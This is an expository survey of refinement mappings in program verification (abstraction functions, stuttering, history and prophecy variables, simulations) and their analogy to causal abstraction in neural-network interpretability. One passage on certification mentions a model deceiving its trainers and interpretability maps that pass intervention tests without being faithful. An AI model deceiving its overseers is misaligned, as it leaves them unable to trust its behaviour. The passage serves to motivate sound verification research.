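# Refinement mappings in program verification and causal abstraction of neural networks

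## Programs, networks and descriptions at two levels

Refinement mappings and causal abstraction are two ways of showing that a short description is true of a complicated system. Refinement mappings come from program verification, the part of computer science concerned with proving that programs do what their designers want. Causal abstraction comes from the study of causality, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability now use it to work out what goes on inside trained neural networks. Both involve a detailed system (a program, a network), a simpler description of it (a specification, an algorithm), and a map that translates states of the system into states of the description. Showing that the description fits requires showing that the translation keeps working while the system runs.

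### Programs as state machines

A running program has a state at every moment, which consists of the values of all its variables. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) uses the example of a clock that displays only the hour, so its state is the value of one variable, hr. Two formulas describe the clock completely. The first gives the initial state, hr = 12. The second gives the allowed steps, where a step is a pair of successive states: if hr is 12 it becomes 1, and otherwise it increases by one. Initial states and allowed steps together make up a state machine. A behaviour is a sequence of states that the system can run through. For the clock, this is 12, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Lamport and Merz take every behaviour to be infinite, so if a program stops, its last state repeats forever.

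A specification describes abstractly what a system may do, as a set of allowed behaviours. For a simple program that takes an input, returns an output and halts, a table of inputs and outputs is enough. Abadi and Lamport (1988) hold in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* that complex systems need the whole sequence of inputs and outputs. A message queue, for instance, never halts, and its specification has to require that messages come out in the order they went in.

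Part of a system's state is visible from outside and part of it is internal. The natural way to specify a queue is to mention the list of elements waiting in it, but users see only what they put in and what they get back. The implementation, the more detailed system that is supposed to meet the specification, may keep the elements in an array and contain nothing that looks like a list. The definition of correctness therefore ignores internal state. An implementation meets a specification if the specification allows every externally visible behaviour of the implementation. Jim Saxe, in a short review printed with Abadi and Lamport's report, gave a hardware example. A client orders a box with a certain circuit in it, and the manufacturer delivers a sealed brick of epoxy with the right wires sticking out and a different circuit inside. Without breaking the brick open, the client can never detect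 the switch if the circuit ordered could have produced every sequence of signals that the brick produces.

Two levels rarely take steps at the same rate, and the definition has to allow for that. *Refinement in State Based Formalisms* (2016) describes a hospital patient watching a clock that shows hours and minutes, with tape over the minute display, so that the patient sees only an hour clock. Between one change of the hour and the next, the clock takes 59 steps that change only the minutes. A specification that required the hour to change at every step would rule out this clock, even though it works correctly. Lamport and Merz therefore write specifications that always permit stuttering steps, which leave the specification's variables unchanged.

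A clock that stays at 12 forever satisfies the two formulas above, because it never takes a wrong step. The formulas express a safety property, a requirement that nothing bad happens. To exclude the stopped clock, we have to add a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. More generally, the definition allows an implementation to do less than the specification allows, as long as it never does anything else.

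Proving all this about a real program directly is hard, because there are usually infinitely many behaviours and each is infinitely long. The proof therefore usually relies on a refinement mapping, a function from implementation states to specification states that maps allowed behaviours to allowed behaviours. Most of the checking then involves only single steps.

### The commuting diagram

Comparing two levels requires a way to interpret one in terms of the other. In an example from Abadi and Lamport, a register should start at the integer −3 according to its specification, and the implementation starts it with the bits 1111100. Whether this is correct depends on how the bits encode integers. They represent −3 if a number is negated by flipping all its bits, but −4 in two's complement, which nearly all computers use today.

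Once there is a reading of a machine's states, one can ask whether it still holds after a computation. Suppose a machine stores two numbers in binary, 01 and 10, and its adder outputs 11. Someone who wants the sum in decimal can let the machine add and then read 11 as 3, or read the inputs as 1 and 2 and add those in decimal.

```
 1 and 2  ---- add in decimal ---->  3
    ^                                ^
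    | read                           | read
    |                                |
01 and 10 ---- add in binary  ----> 11
```

The diagram commutes if, for every input, computing and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then computing. An adder that doesn't carry also turns 01 and 10 into 11, but it turns 01 and 01 into 00, which maps to 0, while decimal addition gives 2. This adder is right for 9 of the 16 pairs of two-bit numbers, the ones in which the two numbers never have a 1 in the same place.

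*When does a physical system compute?* (2013) uses the sum of 01 and 10 as its running example, with an actual machine as the lower level. The user encodes the numbers as a physical state, lets the machine run, and decodes the result. Computers are useful because, once the diagram commutes, the user can take the physical route alone, even to a sum that no one has worked out. *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) adds that the user is then relying on confidence in the machine, since there is no independent answer to compare with. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) uses the same sum but requires agreement only up to a tolerance ε.

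For mathematical objects, confidence can come from a proof. *Logical Foundations*, a textbook that teaches proof with the proof-checking program Coq, has an exercise in its chapter *Induction* in which students prove that a diagram for counting commutes. They show that adding one to a binary number and then converting it to an ordinary number gives the same result as converting first and then adding one. If the binary number is zero, both routes give 1. If it ends in 0, adding one changes the last digit to 1, which raises the value by one. If it ends in 1, its value is 2*n* + 1, where *n* is the value of the digits before the last. Adding one changes the last digit to 0 and adds one to the earlier digits. Those digits form a shorter number, for which the claim already holds, so their value becomes *n* + 1. The value of the whole number is then 2(*n* + 1), which is one more than 2*n* + 1.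 The proof covers every binary number, including those too long for any machine to store.

Program verification has used this square since C.A.R. Hoare's work of 1972. *Data Refinement Refined*, by He, Hoare and Sanders, describes the method. The programmer supplies an abstraction function, which maps each concrete value in the program to the abstract value it represents, and proves that each operation changes the concrete data in a way that matches the intended abstract operation.

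### Neural networks as causal models

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer is another list of numbers, called activations. To get one activation, the network multiplies the activations of the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good.

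Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a network small enough to run by hand. It has four inputs, which can be 0 or 1, then two hidden layers of four activations each, then one output. The first hidden layer contains

ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃).

Write *d* for the sum of the first two activations and *e* for the sum of the last two. Then *d* is 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ and 0 if they are equal, and *e* does the same job for *x*₃ and *x*₄. The second hidden layer contains ReLU(*d* − *e*), ReLU(*e* − *d*), *d* and *e*, and the output is

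*y* = ReLU(|*d* − *e*| − 0.99(*d* + *e*)).

The output is 0.01 when exactly one of the two pairs differs and 0 in every other case. (The minus sign before 0.99 is essential. With a plus sign, two differing pairs would give 1.98.)

The network is also a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from others. It has thirteen variables, and its weights and ReLUs supply the functions. Because it has no randomness and no loops, the values of the inputs determine the values of all the other variables. Treating the network as a causal model lets us define an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value instead of the one its function would compute, then recomputes everything that depends on it.

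For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second does not, so *d* = 1, *e* = 0 and the output is 0.01. If we fix the third activation of the first hidden layer at 1 without changing the input, *e* becomes 1, *d* − *e* becomes 0, and the output falls to 0. The inputs *x*₃ and *x*₄ are still equal, but the later layers compute exactly what they would have computed if the two had been different.

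Geiger, Harding and Icard compare this network with a circuit of three logic gates. The gate B₁ gives 1 if the first two inputs are equal, B₂ gives 1 if the last two are equal, and C gives 1 if B₁ and B₂ have the same value. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the circuit has B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and C = 0. Intervening to set B₂ to 0 changes C to 1. If one reads a network output of 0 as C = 1 and a positive output as C = 0, the network and the circuit agree both before and after the intervention. The agreement after the intervention adds information, because many programs solve this puzzle without comparing the last two inputs with each other, and such a program may contain nothing that one could change to get the effect of changing B₂.

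In causal abstraction, the network is the low-level model and the circuit is the high-level model. The theory requires the two to agree over a class of interventions, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) express this requirement as a commuting diagram in *Causal Abstraction*. Intervening on the low-level model, running it and translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention first and then running the high-level model. They give the example of computer hardware, where the low-level model describes bits of memory and the high-level model describes the assembly code the hardware carries out.

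For a large language model, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, likewise treat each number in one layer, at one position in the text, as a variable. When a network and an algorithm behave alike under interventions, they say informally that the network "implements" the algorithm, the same word Abadi and Lamport use for programs. Experiments of this kind are unusually clean because researchers can read every activation in a network exactly and overwrite it with any number, whereas nobody can set the state of a brain or an economy at will.

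### The question for certification

A refinement proof covers every run of a program, including untested ones. Could a map from a network's activations to an algorithm do the same for the network?

The answer matters to people who hope to certify AI systems by understanding how they work internally. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that standard safety measures based on behaviour are not robust against failures such as a model deceiving its trainers. They also warn that safety guarantees that rest on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A developer might show an inspector a ten-line algorithm for how a model decides whether to help with a dangerous request, along with a proof that the algorithm never agrees to help. What the inspector can conclude about the model depends on the map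 between it and the algorithm, and on how much anyone has established about that map. This is a practical worry because Sutter and colleagues found maps that do well on the usual intervention tests by connecting parts of a network that are causally unconnected in its normal operation.

Networks also differ from software in where the specification comes from. People normally write a program's specification themselves and have to show that the program meets it, but nobody writes one for the inner workings of a trained network. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn and not what they learn. The high-level description therefore has to be found, together with a way of reading the activations in its terms. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues remark that for many tasks it is easy to devise an algorithm that a person can follow, and that the crucial question is when such an algorithm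 is faithful to the network. They use a version of the pairs puzzle with shapes in place of bits. They built one network by hand, choosing the weights so that it would follow the obvious algorithm, and trained another on the same task. They report that the trained network's weights give no insight into whether it implements that algorithm.

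## Abstraction functions and refinement mappings

*Proof of correctness of data representations* (Hoare, 1972) proposed a method, centred on the commuting square, for simplifying proofs about programs. The method applies when a programmer thinks in terms of one kind of data, such as a set of numbers, but stores another, such as an array.

### Hoare's method

The method requires the programmer to supply an abstraction function and a representation invariant. The abstraction function maps concrete values to abstract ones. It has to run in this direction because one abstract object may have many implementations (Meyer, 2016, *Class invariants*). The representation invariant is a condition that a concrete value must satisfy to represent an abstract value.

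Write *A* for the abstraction function, *I* for the invariant, *op* for an operation in the program and *OP* for the abstract operation it should carry out. The programmer has to prove, for every concrete value *c* that satisfies *I*, that

*A*(*op*(*c*)) = *OP*(*A*(*c*)), and *op*(*c*) also satisfies *I*.

The starting value must satisfy *I* too, and must represent the right abstract value.

Suppose a program stores a set of at most 100 whole numbers in an array *a* with 100 places and a counter *n*. The abstraction function maps the array and counter to the set {*a*[1], …, *a*[*n*]} and ignores any values in later places. When *n* = 2, an array that starts with 5, 7 and one that starts with 7, 5 both represent {5, 7}. The invariant is that *n* lies between 0 and 100 and the first *n* entries are all different. The program starts with *n* = 0, which represents the empty set.

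To insert *x*, the program searches the first *n* places and does nothing if it finds *x*. Otherwise it adds one to *n* and writes *x* in place *n*. To remove *x*, it searches for the first place *i* that holds *x*, copies the last entry *a*[*n*] into place *i*, and subtracts one from *n*. If it doesn't find *x*, it changes nothing.

Removal satisfies Hoare's condition. If *x* is in place *i*, the invariant guarantees that no other place in use holds *x*. After the operation, the first *n* − 1 places hold every old entry except *x*, once each, so their entries are still all different and represent the old set without *x*, as the condition requires.

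Without the requirement that the entries differ, the square may not commute. For example, the array 5, 7, 5 with *n* = 3 represents {5, 7}. Removing 5 copies the last 5 into the first place and lowers *n* to 2, which leaves 5, 7. This array still represents {5, 7}, but removing 5 from the abstract set gives {7}.

The mistake behind such a failure may be in a different operation. If insertion skipped its search, inserting 5 into the array 5, 7 would produce 5, 7, 5. Insertion's own square would still commute, since adding 5 to {5, 7} changes nothing. Only a later removal would give a wrong result. Each operation therefore has to preserve the invariant as well as match its abstract counterpart. An operation may break the invariant if it restores it before finishing. Removal usually does this between copying the last entry and lowering the counter, when the array holds that entry twice.

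*Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems* (Shaw, 2025) splits the proof for each operation into three theorems. The first is that the code meets its own specification. The second is that the code can run whenever the abstract operation is permitted. The third is that the code's result, mapped through the abstraction function, meets the specification of the abstract operation. The second theorem matters here because the array can fill up. Inserting a new number is permitted when the set has fewer than 100 elements. The invariant that all entries differ makes *n* equal to the size of the set, so the array has a free place. Without it, one hundred 5s could fill the array while representing a set with a single element, leaving no room for a 7.

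If a program accesses the array only through these operations, induction on the number of calls shows that it always gets the answers a real set would give. Tennent writes in *Correctness of Data Representations in Algol-like Languages* that Hoare called the validity of his method "a fairly obvious theorem". Tennent adds that for a long time no one could prove it rigorously for realistic programming languages, because there was no satisfactory mathematical account of local variables.

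Even if every operation on an object preserves an invariant, other code can break it by changing the object's data directly. Meyer describes a bank account that stores a list of deposits, a list of withdrawals and a balance, with the invariant that the balance is total deposits minus total withdrawals. Every operation on the account preserves it. But if another part of the program has access to the list of deposits, it can add an entry of 80 without updating the balance. The balance then no longer matches the lists, even though each piece of code works as its author intended.

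### The four conditions on a refinement mapping

Hoare's method treats one operation at a time, from start to finish. In a concurrent system, however, many operations are in progress at once, and correctness concerns entire behaviours. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) says that the refinement mapping generalizes Hoare's function to such systems. Lamport recalls in a note on his 1988 paper with Abadi that the use of refinement mappings was well established by the mid-1980s.

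Abadi and Lamport describe the specification and the implementation in the same form, as a state machine with a supplementary property, which normally expresses liveness. A refinement mapping is a function *f* from implementation states to specification states that meets four conditions:

1. The visible part of *f*(*s*) is the same as the visible part of *s*, for every implementation state *s*.
2. If *s* is an initial state of the implementation, *f*(*s*) is an initial state of the specification.
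3. If the implementation can step from *s* to *t*, then either the specification can step from *f*(*s*) to *f*(*t*), or *f*(*s*) = *f*(*t*).
4. If the implementation allows a behaviour, applying *f* to each of its states gives a behaviour that satisfies the specification's supplementary property.

The third condition is a looser form of Hoare's square. A specification may permit several next states, so the implementation only has to reach a state that maps to one of them, or to the same specification state as before.

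For example, an hour-and-minute clock can implement an hour clock. The hour clock starts at any hour from 1 to 12, and each step replaces *hr* by (*hr* mod 12) + 1, so 1 follows 12. Its liveness requirement is that the hour keeps advancing forever. The hour-and-minute clock adds a second variable, *min*, which starts anywhere from 0 to 59. Each tick replaces *min* by (*min* + 1) mod 60. The tick also advances the hour if *min* was 59, and otherwise leaves the hour unchanged. The liveness requirement for this clock is that it never stops ticking.

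The refinement mapping *f*(*hr*, *min*) = *hr* discards the minutes. Only the hour is visible, and *f* preserves it. It maps initial states to initial states. The third condition has two cases. If *min* is 59, the tick changes the hour exactly as the hour clock would. If *min* is less than 59, the hour stays the same, and so does the mapped state. For the fourth condition, the non-negative whole number 59 − *min* falls by one at each tick until it reaches 0, and the next tick changes the hour. It cannot keep falling forever, so the hour will always change again.

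### Stuttering

Most ticks of this clock, such as the one from 7:20 to 7:21, are stuttering steps, and the third condition has to allow them. Lamport (2018) argues in *Stuttering Steps* that there is no global beat to which all systems keep time, so a proof should not treat the hour clock as running on a slower beat and count its steps separately. He compares a behaviour to the frames of a film. Every state that the system reaches has to appear in at least one frame. If the camera runs faster, the same state fills several frames, and the result is still a valid film of the same system. A specification that prohibited repeated frames would constrain the camera as well as the clock. Lamport also notes that the equation *x* + *y* = 1 leaves open whether there is a variable *z* and what it does. By contrast, a specification that required the minute display to change at every step would in effect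 deny that the universe contains a clock with seconds.

Computers stutter in this sense all the time, because one step of a specification can take a machine many steps. The MIT course handout *Generalizing Abstraction Functions* (2006) describes a memory whose specification replaces the whole contents in one step, while the code writes one address at a time. Partway through, the code's memory holds a mixture of old and new values, which corresponds to no state of the specification. The abstraction function therefore treats the whole write as finished once the first address changes, and the remaining writes are stuttering steps. This works because the code makes readers wait until the last address is written, so they never see the mixture.

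Mappings can also do more than discard detail. *Refinement in State Based Formalisms* includes a clock whose hour and minute displays change at slightly different moments. Between 7:59 and 8:00, it briefly shows either 7:00 or 8:59, depending on which display changes first. To distinguish a real 7:00 from a temporary one, Lamport adds an internal variable, *chg*, that is true while the clock is between hours. The task is to map this clock to the old one, which goes straight from 7:59 to 8:00.

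| New clock shows | *chg* | Mapped to |
|---|---|---|
| 7:59 | false | 7:59 |
| 7:00 (minutes changed first) | true | 7:59 |
| 8:59 (hour changed first) | true | 8:00 |
| 8:00 | false | 8:00 |

Whichever display changes first, one of the two steps now maps to the old clock's step and the other to a stuttering step. The formula printed in Lamport's note is correct only when the minutes change first. It replaces the minutes with 59 when they show 0 and *chg* is true, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. If the hour changes first, a clock going from 7:59 to 8:00 shows 8:59 in mid-change. The formula maps this to 8:59, but the old clock cannot go from 7:59 to 8:59, so the step violates the third condition.

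### From single steps to infinite behaviours

Let *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … be any behaviour that the implementation allows. By the second condition, *f*(*s*₀) is an initial state of the specification. By the third condition, if the mapped sequence is correct up to *f*(*s*ₖ), it is also correct up to *f*(*s*ₖ₊₁). By induction, it is correct up to every finite point. Any illegal step would occur at some finite point, so the infinite sequence has none. The fourth condition ensures that the mapped behaviour meets the specification's liveness requirement, and the first ensures that it looks the same from outside as the original. The specification therefore allows all of the implementation's externally visible behaviour.

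For the hour-and-minute clock, the two cases of the third condition cover every tick of every behaviour, including behaviours that nobody has watched. Abadi and Lamport call the first three conditions local, because checking them only requires reasoning about single states and pairs of states. The fourth is not local, since a stopped clock is correct up to every finite point and induction along the behaviour can't detect that it has stopped. Proofs of the fourth condition usually need a quantity that cannot decrease forever, such as the minutes left in the hour.

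Taken literally, the third condition covers steps from every state, including states that the system never reaches. This often makes it false for a correct system. Suppose a clock stores the next hour in a variable *nx*. On the hour, it copies *nx* into *hr* and then advances *nx* by one hour. In the state *hr* = 7, *nx* = 3, the hour would next change from 7 to 3, which the hour clock prohibits. This clock never reaches that state if it starts with *nx* = (*hr* mod 12) + 1.

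The remedy is to use an invariant, as in Hoare's method. We prove that *nx* = (*hr* mod 12) + 1 in the initial state and that each step preserves this equation. The equation then holds in every reachable state, so we need to check the third condition only for steps from states where it holds.

A true invariant can be too weak to prove by induction. On this clock, *hr* always lies between 1 and 12, but induction on that claim alone fails because the state *hr* = 7, *nx* = 40 satisfies it and the next change of hour violates it. The equation for *nx* is a stronger claim, but it is easier to prove because the induction step can assume more.

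### Forward simulation

Sometimes an implementation state corresponds to several specification states, and no function can map it to the right one. The MIT handout describes a database that reports the size, mean and variance of a collection of numbers. Its specification keeps the whole collection, but the code keeps only the count, the sum and the sum of the squares, which are enough to calculate all three.

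The collections {1, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 7} both have count 3, sum 12 and sum of squares 62, so the code is in the same state after a user enters either one. A function would have to map this state to one collection. If it mapped the state to {1, 5, 6}, it would fail when a user who had entered 2 and 3 added 7, because the specification would have to go from {2, 3} to {1, 5, 6} by adding 7. If it mapped the state to {2, 3, 7}, it would fail in the same way when a user who had entered 1 and 5 added 6.

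One can restore a function by adding a variable to the code that records the collection. The alternative is to replace the function by a relation, which may connect one implementation state to many specification states. A relation is a forward simulation if it meets two conditions:

- Every initial state of the implementation is related to some initial state of the specification.
- If reachable states *t* and *s* are related and the implementation steps from *t* to *t*′, then the specification can go from *s* to some *s*′ that is related to *t*′, with the same visible effect.

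In the second condition, the specification may take one step, several or none. For the database, the relation pairs each code state with every collection that has the same count, sum and sum of squares. Adding a number *v* raises these by 1, *v* and *v*² in both the code state and the collection, so the new states are still related. Related states give the same answers to every query.

The proof that a forward simulation suffices resembles the earlier induction. In MIT's version, the two systems run in parallel. The specification starts in a state related to the implementation's and matches each implementation step with one that looks the same from outside. The second condition guarantees that a matching step always exists. Apart from liveness, which is treated separately, a refinement mapping is the special case in which each implementation state is related to exactly one specification state.

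The idea of simulation is slightly older than Hoare's paper, which cites it. Milner's *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971) introduced a simulation relation between programs and a technique for proving that it holds, which is to write down the pairs of related states and then check each pair separately. The computer scientist Davide Sangiorgi, quoted in the history *where simulation came from* (2025), considers this proof technique perhaps the most important contribution of these papers. The same history reproduces part of a handwritten memo of 1970 in which Milner explained his motivation. He wrote that programmers often store data in an unnatural form for speed but go on thinking about the natural objects. He wanted to show how the real program simulates "the ideal program that never got written".

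Milner also wanted to know when two programs carry out the same algorithm. He counted two programs as equivalent if each simulates the other, even if they represent data or control the order of their steps differently. He called each class of equivalent programs an approximation to an algorithm.

### The map as a witness

In Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, the claim that one program implements another becomes a logical implication together with a substitution. The clock with the unsynchronized displays illustrates both. Written with ∃ for "there is a sequence of values", the theorem is

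(∃ *chg* : new clock) ⇒ (∃ *min* : old clock).

The right-hand side means that one can add minutes to the observed hours so that the old clock could have produced the result. These need not be the minutes that the new clock displays. To prove that such minutes exist, one uses the mapping, which gives an expression for them to substitute for *min* in the old clock's specification. This expression is used only in the proof and does not appear in the theorem.

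Logicians call an object that proves an existence claim in this way a witness. For example, the equations 65 = 1 + 64 and 65 = 16 + 49 each prove that 65 is a sum of two squares, and someone who uses the result needn't know which one the proof contained. Programmers treat the abstraction function of a data type similarly, as something the type's users needn't know. Lecture notes from the University of Washington (2023) leave both the function and the representation invariant out of the data type's specification because they concern the implementation.

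Two systems can also have several refinement mappings between them. Suppose a specification has a visible counter that starts at 0 and a hidden bit that may start at 0 or 1. Each step adds one to the counter and flips the bit. The implementation has only the counter. One mapping sets the bit to 0 when the counter is even and to 1 when it is odd, and another does the reverse. The two mappings give the bit opposite values in every state, but both satisfy all the conditions, so either can be used to prove that the implementation implements the specification.

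## When a refinement mapping must exist: history and prophecy variables

A refinement mapping proves that an implementation is correct, but a correct implementation may not have one. The mapping has to compute the specification's hidden state from the implementation's current state, which may not contain enough information. The missing information may depend on the past or on the future, and one can usually supply it by adding a variable to the implementation for the proof.

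### Missing information about the past

Lamport and Merz give a simple example in their 2017 guide to such variables. A user enters whole numbers one at a time. A server replies to each with Hi if it is the largest so far, Lo if it is the smallest, Both if it is both, and None if it is neither. The specification stores the set of all numbers entered, while the implementation stores only their minimum and maximum. The two give the same replies to the same inputs.

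Suppose one user enters 1, 5, 3 and another enters 1, 5, 4. After the last reply, which is None in both cases, the implementation is in the same state for both users, with minimum 1 and maximum 5. The specification's set must be {1, 3, 5} for the first user and {1, 4, 5} for the second, because it starts empty and each reply adds exactly the number just entered. As with the MIT handout's database, no function can recover what the implementation has discarded. Each system implements the other, but a refinement mapping exists only from the specification to the implementation, because a set determines its minimum and maximum.

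Adding a history variable *h* solves the problem. A history variable records an implementation's past without changing what the implementation does. Here, *h* starts as the empty set, and each reply adds the latest number to it. The refinement mapping then uses *h* as the specification's set. The real server doesn't need to include *h*.

This is legitimate only if the implementation with *h* has the same visible behaviours as the one without it. Abadi and Lamport give rules that guarantee this:

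- Ignoring *h*, the initial states are the same as before.
- Ignoring *h*, every step is a step of the original implementation or a stuttering step.
- Whatever the value of *h*, every step that the original could take is still possible, with some new value of *h*.
- The supplementary property places the same requirement on the original variables as before and none on *h*.

The rules on initial states and steps ensure that *h* adds no new behaviour. No behaviour disappears either, because the rule that every step stays possible lets us take any original behaviour and choose a starting value for *h*, then a value after the first step, and so on forever. A variable that counted the inputs and stopped the server after ten would break this rule.

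In practice, an easy way to satisfy the rules is to write an equation for the starting value of *h* and, for each kind of step, an equation that gives the new value of *h* in terms of its old value and the other variables.

One could also argue that the problem is in the specification, which stores more than it needs. Lamport and Merz acknowledge this argument but reply that storing information about the past can make a specification simpler.

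### Choices made too early

Recording the past does not help if the specification makes a choice before the implementation does. In another of Lamport and Merz's examples, a system sends whole numbers one at a time. A visible variable *x* holds the number in transit and is blank when there is none. In the specification, a hidden variable *z* already holds the next number while *x* is blank. The implementation has no *z* and picks each number when it sends it.

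Both systems can send any sequence of numbers. But a refinement mapping has to give *z* a value when *x* is blank, and the implementation can still send any number next. If the mapping gives *z* the value 7 and the implementation then sends 3, the specification doesn't allow the mapped step. A history variable doesn't help, because the rules for adding one require every next number to stay possible, whatever the variable's value.

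The proof needs a prophecy variable, which predicts an implementation's future without changing its behavior. This variable, *p*, starts as any whole number. The system can send only the number *p*, and *p* then takes an arbitrary new value. Receiving a number leaves *p* unchanged. The mapping sets *z* to *p* when *x* is blank and makes *z* blank otherwise.

In his note on the Abadi and Lamport paper, Lamport writes that Jim Saxe found a simple example for which history variables were not enough, and devised a more complicated kind of mapping to handle it. Lamport realized that an ordinary refinement mapping would work if one added a variable that predicts the future. He then remembered a queue from Herlihy and Wing's paper on linearizability, which requires each operation on shared data to seem to happen at a single instant between its start and its end. The blog Surfing Complexity (2024)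 says this queue prompted the idea. The acknowledgements in the 1988 report call the queue the first example Abadi and Lamport saw for which history variables were not enough, and credit Saxe with the suggestion behind prophecy variables.

When several processes add items to Herlihy and Wing's queue at once, the order in which the items will leave can still be undetermined after they have been added. But the specification's hidden list must be ordered as soon as the items are added. A prophecy variable can supply that order by predicting the order in which the items will leave.

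### Why the prophecy rule runs backwards

When *p* is 7, the system cannot send 3, although the original could. A prophecy variable therefore has to break the rule that every step the original could take from a state stays possible, because a prediction must rule out some futures. Each original behaviour must still be possible under some sequence of predictions.

Abadi and Lamport ensure this with a rule that starts from the end of a step. If the original implementation can step from *s* to *t*, then for every prediction *q* that is possible in *t*, there must be a prediction *p* in *s* such that the new system can step from *s* with *p* to *t* with *q*. The sending example satisfies this rule because, if a step sends 3, the prediction before the step could have been 3 whatever the prediction is afterwards.

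For a finite behaviour, we choose any prediction for the last state and use the rule to find one for each earlier state, working backwards to the first. An infinite behaviour has no last state, so Abadi and Lamport also require each state to have at least one possible prediction and only finitely many. Working backwards from the *n*th state gives a sequence of predictions that is correct up to that point, for every *n*. Since the first state has only finitely many possible predictions, at least one of them must begin correct sequences of every length. We fix that one and repeat the argument for each later state in turn.

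The number of predictions must be finite. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by one until it stops, at 9 at the latest, and *p* predicts how many increments are left. If *p* is 2 after the counter goes from 5 to 6, it was 3 before, so the backward rule holds. At most ten predictions are possible in any state, so the number is finite.

Without the upper limit, the counter may also go up forever. The backward rule still holds for every step, but the counter can rise only as many times as the initial value of *p*. This rules out the infinite behaviour 0, 1, 2, …, although each of its finite beginnings is still possible. In effect, the new variable adds a liveness requirement that the counter eventually stop.

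### Stuttering variables

A refinement mapping may also not exist because the specification takes more steps than the implementation. Abadi and Lamport describe two clocks that show hours and minutes but hide the seconds. The specification advances one second at a time and the implementation ten, so the specification takes 60 steps per minute and the implementation takes 6. A refinement mapping turns each implementation step into at most one specification step, so 6 implementation steps cannot produce the 60 that the specification requires.

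The remedy is to add nine stuttering steps before each tick of the implementation. Abadi and Lamport designed their prophecy variables to do this as well, but Lamport and Merz use a separate stuttering variable, *s*, which is normally 0. Before a tick, *s* jumps to 9 and counts down to 1 while the time stays the same. The clock then ticks as *s* returns to 0. Whenever *s* is positive, the mapping adds 10 − *s* seconds to the implementation's time. Between 7:20:50 and 7:21:00, the mapped clock therefore shows every second from 7:20:51 to 7:20:59. The extra steps are harmless because specifications always permit stuttering and each countdown ends.

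### The completeness theorem

Lamport had a hunch that history and prophecy variables were all one needed, and suggested that Abadi try to prove it. In the Abadi and Lamport note, he recalls that the hunch was right but that the proof required hypotheses he had not suspected. The theorem is as follows:

*Suppose an implementation is machine closed and meets a specification that has finite invisible nondeterminism and is internally continuous. Then one can add a history variable to the implementation, and a prophecy variable to the result, so that there is a refinement mapping to the specification.*

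The proof constructs a history variable that records every state so far and a prophecy variable that holds the beginning of some behaviour the specification allows. This beginning includes the specification's hidden state, and its externally visible part matches the recorded past. The refinement mapping returns the last state of this beginning. Because the implementation is correct, at least one matching beginning always exists. There may be several, and some may not fit what the implementation does next, so choosing a suitable one requires predicting the implementation's future steps.

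**Machine closure** means that every finite run of an implementation's state machine can continue in a way that satisfies the supplementary property. Suppose an hour clock's state machine lets the hour jump to any value, and its supplementary property requires the hour to always advance by one. The clock is correct, but a refinement mapping has to match every step the state machine can take, including one from 7 to 3. Extra variables don't help, because the rules add them to the state machine without using the supplementary property.

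**Finite invisible nondeterminism** means that only finitely many hidden histories, ignoring stuttering, are consistent with any finite stretch of visible behaviour. Abadi and Lamport give a specification without this property. It has a visible counter that starts at 0 and a hidden number that may start at any whole number from 0 up. Each step adds one to the counter and subtracts one from the hidden number, until the hidden number is 0. The implementation has only the counter, which must eventually stop.

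Both systems count up to some number and stop. A prophecy variable that fills in the hidden number would need infinitely many possible starting values, which the rules prohibit. Such a variable would be harmless here because the implementation always stops. One could relax the rules to admit any variable that leaves the visible behaviour unchanged, but Abadi and Lamport point out that proving this about a variable is the same kind of task as proving the implementation correct.

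A specification is **internally continuous** if, whenever it excludes a complete behaviour, the behaviour's visible part (which may be infinite) and some finite portion of the whole are enough to show that it is excluded. Suppose a specification has a visible counter that may stop or go on forever, and a hidden bit that never changes. The bit must be 1 if the counter eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. The implementation is the same counter without the bit. It is correct because, for every visible behaviour, some value of the bit satisfies the specification.

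A refinement mapping needs that value at the start. A prophecy variable could predict it with only two possible values, so it meets the finiteness requirement. But no step contradicts a prediction that the counter will stop, so the counter can go on forever with the bit at 1, which the specification excludes. Abadi and Lamport prove that no other prophecy variable works either, even after one adds a history variable.

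In both examples with counters, the difficulty is whether the counter eventually stops. The theorem is much less restrictive for safety properties. Abadi and Lamport show that any safety property has a specification with finite invisible nondeterminism, and that specifications of safety properties are always internally continuous. The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, any specification implements itself, even one that violates the conditions, and the mapping that leaves every state unchanged proves it.

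### Backward simulation

Relations can take the place of extra variables. Forward simulation, which solved the database's problem, deals with missing information about the past. Early choices call for a backward simulation, which is a relation that meets three conditions:

- Every implementation state is related to at least one specification state.
- Every specification state related to an initial implementation state is itself initial.
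- If the implementation steps from *s* to *t*, and *u* is related to *t*, then the specification can reach *u* from some state related to *s*, with the same visible effect.

In the sending example, the relation pairs the implementation's blank state with every specification state where *x* is blank, whatever the value of *z*. If the implementation then sends 3, the specification could have been in the state where *z* was 3.

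Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, prove that a forward simulation exists exactly when one can add a history variable and then find a refinement mapping. The same holds for backward simulations and prophecy variables, as Lynch and Vaandrager define them. Neither kind of simulation alone is enough to verify every correct implementation, but the two together are. He, Hoare and Sanders proved a similar result for data types in 1986, calling the simulations downward and upward.

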